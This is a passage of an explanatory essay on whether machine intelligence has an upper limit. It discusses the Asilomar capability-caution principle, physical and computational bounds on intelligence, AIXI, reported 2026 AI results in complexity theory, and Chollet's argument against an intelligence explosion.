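# Is There a Ceiling on Machine Intelligence, and Should Ethical Planning Assume One?

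## What a ceiling on machine intelligence would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable for decades, and researchers disagree about whether that growth has an upper limit. The Capability Caution Principle states, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." It is number 19 of the 23 guidelines in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference that January at Asilomar, California.

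The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran the conference. The guests included AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists an afternoon session titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the principles were developed. The organisers drew up a list from published reports and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. Small groups reworked the wording on site, and each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

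That figure needs some discounting. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, called most of the principles "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He heard from friends at other tables that reactions ranged from rolled eyes to strong emotion. Almost anyone can support a call for modesty, whatever they privately expect of machines. Even so, about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles, and number 19 appears word for word in the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a state resolution.

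The principle raises the factual question of whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, and how high it is, and the planning question of what people should assume while nobody knows. Answering the factual question does not settle the planning one. Someone who expects AI to stall next year could still think it reckless to base safety rules on that expectation, while people who expect no limit might still want to spend money on present harms first.

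Readers have often taken the principle to mean more than its wording supports. "Strong assumptions regarding upper limits" covers both the assumption that AI will stop near the human level and the assumption that nothing will ever stop it. Yet a month after the conference, Conn (2017) wrote in the Institute's own commentary, *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that until there is concrete evidence it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits". Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, had already read principles 19 and 20 as describing AI's "unlimited potential". "No upper limits" is itself a strong assumption and violates the principle if it is meant as a forecast, but it may not if it is meant as a rule for preparation. An engineer can build a dam to withstand the worst flood in a thousand years without predicting that flood for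 next spring. Conn's word "safer" suggests the second reading, and the two readings can lead to different plans when preparing for the worst case means giving something up.

### What the ceiling would be a ceiling on

A ceiling is a level of capability that machine intelligence cannot pass, or cannot pass under stated conditions. Locating it requires a way to rank systems by capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as intelligent as a single person, meaning that it reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo beats every human at Go but is not a superintelligence, because it does only one thing.

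Human performance is an awkward standard because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a fixed comparison group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably outperforms that group and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. This leaves a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A machine that matched a good specialist in every field but never outperformed a large research organisation would fall in that gap, so a ceiling could lie well above AGI and still rule out superintelligence.

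Both definitions treat intelligence as breadth of performance: the more tasks a system does well, the more intelligent it is. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a compact version under the name "adaptive reach". Take a stock of tasks or environments $\mu$, draw one of them, $e$, at random, and let $S_e(\pi)$ be the probability that system $\pi$ succeeds at it. Adaptive reach is the average of those probabilities:

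$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\left[S_e(\pi)\right]$$

This measure is an average of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, whatever machine is built. It is still an open question how close to 1 a real system can come, how far below it people are, and which tasks belong in the stock, a choice that physics alone does not settle. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues rely on, includes every task that a computer could in principle specify and gives simpler tasks more weight. Its highest scorer, an idealised agent called AIXI, cannot run on any computer.

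François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one program needs a million games to reach master strength at chess and another needs a hundred, they end up equally capable, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet infers a ceiling from this definition in a post that Towell quotes and mostly rejects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and says raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little visible difference.

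If intelligence is such a ratio, it has a ceiling by definition, but that ceiling need not limit what a machine can do. A perfectly efficient learner would still do more with more data, computing power and time, so its abilities could keep growing while the ratio stayed at its maximum. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a practical weakness in the definition, which is that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring only aptitude for those puzzles. For ethics and safety, what a system can do usually matters more than how efficiently it learned to do it, although efficient learning affects how soon a capability appears and how many people have it.

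### Six places where progress could stop

The philosopher Toby Ord, who was also at Asilomar, has sorted the possible ceilings by what would cause them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August, was concerned with AI systems that help to build their successors, but most of his list applies to AI progress of any sort:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, and it could lose a game whose rules favour the other player.
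- Intelligence per unit of resource may have a limit. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, so a mind that needed the energy of many stars would have to wait for a slow expansion outward.
- The hardware paradigm may have a limit. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of the computation that physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm may have a limit. The best possible neural network could get much less out of a given amount of computing power than some other kind of program would.
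- Training data may run short. People never write down much of what they know, such as how a task feels in the hands, and a system has little to learn that from.
- Progress may stall earlier still. The AI that starts a loop of self-improvement could have flaws that keep the loop from getting far.

Only a limit on intelligence itself would apply no matter what anyone built. A limit on silicon lasts until someone makes a better kind of chip, and a shortage of data lasts until someone collects more. All three would look alike because capability would stop rising for a while, so a plateau is poor evidence about whether intelligence itself has a limit. It may still be excellent evidence about the next decade, which is as far ahead as most plans extend.

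Ord complains that earlier writers tend to skip the lower items. They assume that self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. Progress might level off well below those limits, and at different heights for projects that started from different hardware or algorithms. Nobody can yet say which limit would stop progress first. Genewein and colleagues, who discuss many of the same obstacles, conclude that no reliable forecast of the ceiling's height is possible today.

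### Height, speed, power and permission

A ceiling limits how high capability can go. Ord distinguishes this from a limit on how fast capability can rise. If the gain per year is capped, capability eventually grows linearly, and if the percentage gain per year is capped, it eventually grows exponentially. Capability keeps rising under either cap, and growth of even 10% a year eventually passes any fixed level. Ord thinks the most likely cause of a speed limit is that each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to design, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades.

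A ceiling on machine intelligence would limit how capable a system people have to plan for, but it wouldn't guarantee them time to prepare, since machines could reach a modest ceiling quickly. A limit on the speed of progress would give people that time, though they still wouldn't know how capable machines would eventually become.

Intelligence is also distinct from power over the world. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies a book warning against superintelligence, grants that gains in intelligence may not always lead to gains in power. A machine could design an experiment in a second and then wait months for the cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues list such obstacles among the reasons a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They add that we cannot tell from the known limits whether it could cure ageing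 or restore the climate. Ord's limit on intelligence is partly a limit on power, because a perfect player can lose an unfair game for lack of a winning move without being any less intelligent.

All of these limits are natural, meaning that physics, mathematics, data or the tasks themselves set them, whatever people decide. An imposed limit is a level that people agree not to exceed or that the law forbids them to exceed. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute campaigned for such a limit, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The campaign makes sense only if the natural ceiling is, or might be, high enough to allow superintelligence.

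Ord mentions restrictions that companies or legislators might place on self-improving AI, including a maximum capability gain per month, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on particular methods. A monthly maximum limits how fast capability grows but sets no final level. A compulsory pause does cap the level, for as long as the pause lasts. Unlike natural limits, imposed ones are rules that people can break or deliberately raise later.

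### How the scale changes the picture

Even if researchers agreed on which of any two systems is more intelligent, they would still have to choose a numerical scale, and that choice affects whether progress seems to speed up, hold steady or reach a limit. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings measure players' strength on a logarithmic scale. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 in the stronger player's favour. Papers sometimes report that chess programs improve "only" linearly because their ratings climb by similar amounts each year, but equal steps in rating multiply the odds.

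Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and the program gains 100 points a year. The last column counts a draw as half a win.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The columns describe the same progress by the program, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out just under 100%. A person who saw only the scores would conclude that returns were diminishing severely and that a ceiling was near.

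Some differences between measures don't affect whether progress has a ceiling. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo ratings and odds are similar because ratings rise with the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit if the odds do. Progress may follow a differently shaped curve on each scale, but it has a ceiling on both or on neither. The expected score is not similar to either of them, since it stays below 100% however high the rating climbs. Anyone who claims that progress is slowing therefore needs to defend their choice of scale, while a claim that one system outranks another needs no such defence as long as the scales put systems in the same order.

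Conversely, a measure can go to infinity while nothing extraordinary happens. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures, the average amount of work it completes before it makes a mistake. If a system's error rate falls from one task in a hundred to one in a thousand, and then to zero, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity. Its reliability goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, which Ord points out is neither impossible nor paradoxical. He compares the case to the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description broke down and physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates was the cause.

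The "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation group METR, a widely used measure of AI progress, behaves in much the same way. It is the length of the computer tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR uses, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning continually or from few examples, and a different system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

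## What physics and mathematics prove about upper limits

A machine's intelligence, however people measure it, depends on computation, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can do. Mathematics adds limits that more computation does not remove. These are the most certain natural ceilings anyone has found, because they don't depend on forecasts about chips or data. But most of them lie very far above present machines, and it is surprisingly hard to infer from them what a machine could or couldn't achieve.

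### How much computation matter allows

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how fast a computer could run if it weighed one kilogram, filled one litre and put all of its energy to use. Every computation switches physical parts from one state to another that a measurement could tell apart. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time $\Delta t$ for each switch, which shrinks as the average energy $E$ grows:

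$$\Delta t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

The symbol $\hbar$ stands for the reduced Planck constant, about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. If the whole kilogram is counted as energy using $E = mc^2$, the machine has $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules and can perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components does not raise the total rate, because each component then runs more slowly.

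An older figure, Bremermann's limit, is $mc^2/h$ (where $h$ is $2\pi\hbar$), or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's number. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Hans Bremermann's derivation for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The answer was still about right, partly because mass, the speed of light and Planck's constant combine into a rate in only one way.

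Memory has a limit too. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, caps the number of bits $I$ in a region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$:

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

For a kilogram in a litre, the bound is about $10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd estimates that matter and radiation at that density would hold only about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, and that only a black hole reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only about $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits.

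Nobody expects to build Lloyd's machine, because its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram could perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic. A current AI chip performs around $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, so the gap exceeds twenty orders of magnitude even after allowing for the many logical steps in each arithmetic operation.

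The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large computer can work together. In Lloyd's litre-sized machine, a bit could flip some $10^{10}$ times while a signal crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to happen locally and in parallel. A computer as wide as the Earth would need about 40 milliseconds to send a message across, which is over 100 million clock cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor. It could do an enormous amount of total work, but its extra size would help little on problems where each step depends on the one before.

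### What 20 watts could do

For practical purposes the tightest physical limit concerns heat. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at temperature $T$:

$$E_{\text{bit}} \ge k_B T \ln 2$$

Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ is $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, so erasing one bit at room temperature (300 kelvin) takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ such erasures a second.

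Comparing this with brains and chips requires a conversion, because estimates for both count arithmetic operations, and a conventional circuit erases many bits in each operation. The table assumes a round thousand erasures per operation for illustration. The brain figure comes from a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, in which Joe Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. The chip is Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, which performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, and newer chips do somewhat better.

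| Running on 20 watts | Arithmetic operations a second |
|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, at 1,000 erasures per operation | $7 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Human brain, Carlsmith's estimate | $10^{15}$ |
| H100 chip, scaled down to 20 watts | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |

On these numbers, the brain is a factor of 7,000 below the limit and the chip a factor of about 250,000. The brain figure is uncertain. Carlsmith thought values from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible, and at the top of that range the brain would be within a factor of 70 of the limit. Either way, conventional hardware could in principle become far more efficient than it is now, and nothing in the physics requires improvement to stop at the brain's level.

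Landauer's limit does not apply to all computation either. In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat. Lloyd explains that this was wrong because only operations that lose information must give off heat. An operation such as NOT can be run backwards, so it loses no information and need not give off any heat, whereas AND loses information because different inputs can give the same output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. Real machines make errors, though, and discarding them erases information, so some heat remains.

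Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use Landauer's principle to turn a facility's power supply into a cap on how fast its AI can improve. A one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature could erase at most $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second. This implies a cap on capability only if each unit of improvement needs some minimum number of erasures, and nobody has measured such a minimum. Better algorithms have repeatedly produced more capability from the same number of operations.

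### What no program can do

Some tasks are beyond every computer, whatever its speed or memory. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly in every case whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever on a given input.

Turing's proof starts by supposing that a program H could always decide correctly whether a given program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text. If H answers "finishes", D loops for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it finishes exactly when it does not finish, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

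Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose consequences a computer could list. Some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. The closely related halting problem, which no computer can solve, shows roughly why. If a set of true axioms settled every question of the form "does this program finish?", a computer could solve the halting problem by listing proofs until it reached the answer. Gödel's second theorem is that no such set of axioms can prove its own consistency.

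Ganguly (2025) points out in *Dual Computational Horizons* that these limits hold for any agent that reasons by a computable procedure, however much computing power it has. The preprint also sketches an argument that no such agent can work out, for every environment, how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate.

All of these results rule out a method that works in every case, but they don't rule out solving individual cases. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs finish. A statement that one set of axioms leaves undecided may follow from a stronger set, though people need a reason other than proof to trust the stronger set. The theorems also apply to human reasoning, unless the brain does something no computer can. Famous open problems in mathematics have often turned out to be solvable, though hard. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted proof since 1859, and the computer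 scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* days after Anthropic released a proof of its generalised form.

### The highest possible score

A mathematician can set physical limits aside and ask how well any agent could possibly do with unlimited computation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the question precise in 2007 with the Legg-Hutter score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

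- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Each one includes a task, since it pays out rewards that add up to between 0 and 1.
- $\mu$ is a single environment from that set.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer.
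- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. The best achievable score is below 1, and the agent AIXI achieves it.

1. The score is a weighted sum of expected rewards. Up to a constant factor, it equals the reward an agent can expect in a lottery that draws one environment at random, in proportion to the weights, without revealing which.
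2. As the agent acts and observes, some environments become less likely. Bayes' rule gives the exact revised probabilities.
3. With those probabilities, every plan has a definite expected reward, including the value of whatever the agent would learn along the way. AIXI always takes the first action of the best plan.
4. An agent with a higher score would need a better strategy for the lottery, and AIXI's strategy is already the best one.

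AIXI is the best agent only on average across environments, as a small example shows. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons and ten presses, and each correct press earns a reward of 0.1. The left button is always correct in the first environment, which has weight 1/2, and the right button is always correct in the second, which has weight 1/4. The best agent presses left first and switches to right if that earns nothing. It collects 1.0 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, for a weighted score of 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725. An agent that always presses right scores only 0.25, yet it beats the best agent in the second environment. A score of 0.75 would require knowing the environment before the first press. AIXI also has to learn which environment it is in. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a limit on data efficiency, meaning that no agent can learn from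 fewer observations, averaged over all computable environments.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually produce the right output and which would run forever. This is the halting problem again. A computer can approximate AIXI from below by trying only programs up to some length $\ell$ and stopping each after $t$ steps. The approximation improves as $\ell$ and $t$ grow, but there are about $2^\ell$ programs to try, so each additional bit of length doubles the work, while the environments it adds have half the weight of those one bit shorter. At a length of 100 bits, about as much text as a twelve-letter word, there are already about $10^{30}$ programs. Because the true maximum is uncomputable, no general procedure can determine how far a given approximation falls below it.

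Genewein and colleagues therefore call the brute-force versions more interesting in theory than in practice. But they see a possible link to current systems, because training a large model to predict text amounts to compressing it, which can be viewed as roughly approximating the predictor inside AIXI with limited resources. If so, current methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a theoretical barrier. Genewein and colleagues describe the arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

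There are also objections to the score as a measure of intelligence, and they affect how much can be concluded from its maximum. Program lengths depend on the reference computer. Switching to another one changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians often treat as negligible, but a shift of even 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In the two-button example, if the second environment had the shorter program on the new reference computer, the weights would swap, and the agent that always presses right would outscore the one that always presses left. The ranking of real systems may therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of reference computer.

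Another objection is that the score averages over all computable worlds, while people care about only one. A system could be superb at medicine and engineering yet gain little credit for it, because the score also covers countless tasks nobody will ever face. Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the set would build in strong assumptions about which tasks matter. That is a fair defence of the score as a general theory, but it does not help estimate how much better than a human doctor a machine could become.

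AIXI also cannot model itself, because it considers only computable environments and a world that contains AIXI is not computable. It therefore can't represent the possibility that an action will damage its own hardware, or that another agent of the same kind is reasoning about it. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues that covers agents embedded in their world alongside other agents. That theory is more relevant to physical machines, because they can break and they compete with similar machines.

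### Hard problems and worst cases

Besides the limits set by physics and logic, there are problems that a computer could solve eventually but perhaps not in any useful time. The standard example is satisfiability: given a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables, find a setting that makes it true. Trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. If Lloyd's one-kilogram computer had been testing one setting per operation since the Big Bang, it would not yet have tried every setting for a formula with 230 variables.

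P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. Whether P equals NP was an open question in early December 2026. If they are equal and the algorithms are practical, machines could find proofs and designs about as easily as they check them. If they differ, no algorithm can solve every instance of satisfiability quickly.

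On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which are identical except that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. Computing the determinant takes a modest number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n$ by $n$ table takes at least about $\exp((\log n)^{4/3})$ operations, up to a constant in the exponent. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but much more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ steps of the best known method, so the exact number of operations needed is still unknown.

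Aaronson now puts the probability that P differs from NP at 96%. Two days after the proofs appeared, he wrote in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off.

We would learn little from even that proof about how intelligent machines can become, because it would be about worst cases. A worst-case bound means that for any algorithm some inputs are hard, and those inputs may never come up. In 2006 a team found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although the general travelling-salesman problem is at least as hard as anything in NP. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about approximate answers, which often take far less computation than the worst-case bound suggests.

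Chess is a clearer case because its bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an $n$ by $n$ board takes time exponential in $n$. Computers still overtook every human player, because they play on a board of fixed size, where a result about growing boards does not apply, and they only have to beat their opponents. Typical cases of a problem can also be hard, and encryption depends on this, but showing it takes separate evidence.

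### Proved limits and believed ones

Until recently, many of the limits computer scientists worked with were conjectures. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of them, showing that some had set the limit too high and others too low.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best algorithm for satisfiability would need something like $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for formulas built from clauses of three variables, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than $n$. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder task. Researchers had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis, and all of them lost their support. Aaronson's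 confidence that P differs from NP dropped from 97% to 95%, then rose to 96% after the VP result.

OpenAI's algorithm brings fast satisfiability solving no closer in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version attaining its main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

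Matrix multiplication matters more directly to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ tables of numbers in the schoolbook way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about $n^{2.81}$, and over the following decades researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the product has $n^2$ entries. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, lists the current conjecture that the exponent is exactly 2. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this, though he had never seen a strong argument either way.

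On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon gave an independent proof with an explicit algorithm, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026) also includes one. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With a faster method, one could repeatedly shrink certain networks of small components until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The paper also gives a bound for every matrix size $n$: at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n$ = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

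The older methods also had a proved limit. According to the August catalogue entry, broad generalisations of the dominant technique could never get below about 2.3078. That theorem still holds, but OpenAI got past the limit by using a different technique, much as a new kind of chip would get past a limit on silicon. Even the 9/4 bound applies only to multiplying matrices, and AI could come to rely on some other operation.

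The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, has a similar history. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples, and researchers had proved this optimal only under added restrictions. OpenAI's first improvement, in early October, reduced the number of operations very slightly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote the new exponent on the logarithm as 0.9999999999999 and expected no one to deploy the algorithm soon. By late November OpenAI had proved that about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations are necessary and sufficient in the standard model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, estimates the potential speedup. For a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so the new method could run at most four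 or five times faster than the old one, before overheads.

Multiplying large whole numbers uses the same tool. To multiply 12 by 34, one can combine the digits into 3, 10 and 8 (from 1×3, 1×4 + 2×3, and 2×4) and then carry, which gives 408. A Fourier transform makes the combining step fast for very long numbers. Many researchers thought that roughly $n \log n$ steps was the best possible for $n$-digit numbers, but OpenAI's October release went slightly below that too. In *What AI math is like*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls most of these algorithms "galactic", meaning their fixed overheads are so large that they are slower than older methods at any size anyone would use.

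The $n \log n$ barriers and the limit posited by the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not exist, though many people believed in them. The conjecture that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 was wrong in the other direction, because the real limit turned out to be stricter. Anyone who argues for or against a ceiling on AI from expert beliefs about how much computation a problem requires should expect both kinds of error, however long experts have held those beliefs. The results also changed the proved limits much more than they changed practical computing.

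### From general limits to a particular feat

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit on a superintelligence. Two come from complexity theory and logic, and a third from physical bounds on energy, speed and memory. The other three are that experiments run in real time unless someone can simulate them, that rearranging matter takes time and energy, and that measurements are never complete or perfectly precise. Genewein and colleagues grant that it is hard to tell from such general limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

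Ageing shows why. Keeping a body in repair doesn't take energy on a scale where Landauer's or Lloyd's limits matter. The halting problem rules out a universal program checker, but it has no bearing on any one treatment. Finding the best possible drug might be hard in the worst case, but patients only need one that works. The need for real-time experiments could greatly delay a cure without ruling one out, because a trial that measures how long people live takes decades unless researchers find a reliable early sign of the outcome. Imperfect measurement might rule out a cure if some of the damage proved impossible to detect or reverse, but that depends on facts about cells and tissues that aren't in any of the six rows.

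## Arguments that machines will stop near the human level

The physical limits on computation are far above the human brain's capacity, so anyone who expects machines to stop near the human level needs another reason. Some writers argue from the nature of intelligence, and others from theorems about proof or learning.

### Chollet's specialised minds

In 2017 François Chollet published an essay with the title "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". His target was AI that improves itself, but the argument would count against any plan to build a machine far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In outline, Chollet argued:

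1. No problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. This is the "no free lunch" theorem.
2. Every intelligence is therefore specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
3. A specialised mind works only with the body, upbringing and culture that suit it. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire normal human abilities.
4. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, much as a faster conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output.
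5. So a machine with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in our world than a smart person does.

The theorem in step 1 is true, as a small case shows. Suppose a program is given the results of two coin flips and must predict the third. Three flips have eight possible outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the third flip is heads half the time, whatever the first two were. Predicting a repeat of the last flip is therefore right in four of the eight cases, and so is every other rule. If all longer sequences are equally likely too, even a thousand heads in a row are no reason to expect another.

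We don't live in such a world, and this is the main reply to Chollet. Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use against AI "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky made the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict a coin of unknown bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule starts by forecasting a 1/2 chance of heads, rises to 5/6 after four heads, and is at about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A specialist that always forecasts a 73% chance of heads does better if the coin has exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it within a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule can also learn a bias of 7%, which the specialist cannot. It loses little accuracy by being general, even when there is nothing to learn. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the best possible forecaster scores 1,000 bits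 of surprise, and Laplace's rule scores about 4 more on average.

People are even more general than Laplace's rule. A person shown a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails soon predicts every flip, while the rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads. Generality therefore comes in degrees, at least in a world with patterns, and the theorem doesn't imply that humans have the highest degree.

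Step 2 can support the opposite conclusion. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026) agree that human intelligence is specialised and also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but they expect machines to surpass us. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. If evolution fitted our minds to the tasks that mattered for survival, we may be far from the best possible at everything else.

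Steps 3 and 4 depend on how much experience a mind needs. Yudkowsky accepts that it needs some, but sees no proof that it needs decades. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and became far better than any person within three days of playing against itself. Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs mostly don't solve the world's great problems. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says human brains vary too little for this to show much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, and the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is no evidence about whether humans can reach the Moon.

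The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the IQ argument, but AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could play millions of games and learn who won each one. A machine learning to practice medicine has no such simulator. Chollet's point that some skills may develop slowly is therefore reasonable, but it does not show that those skills have a ceiling.

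### Kelly, Walsh and the missing scale

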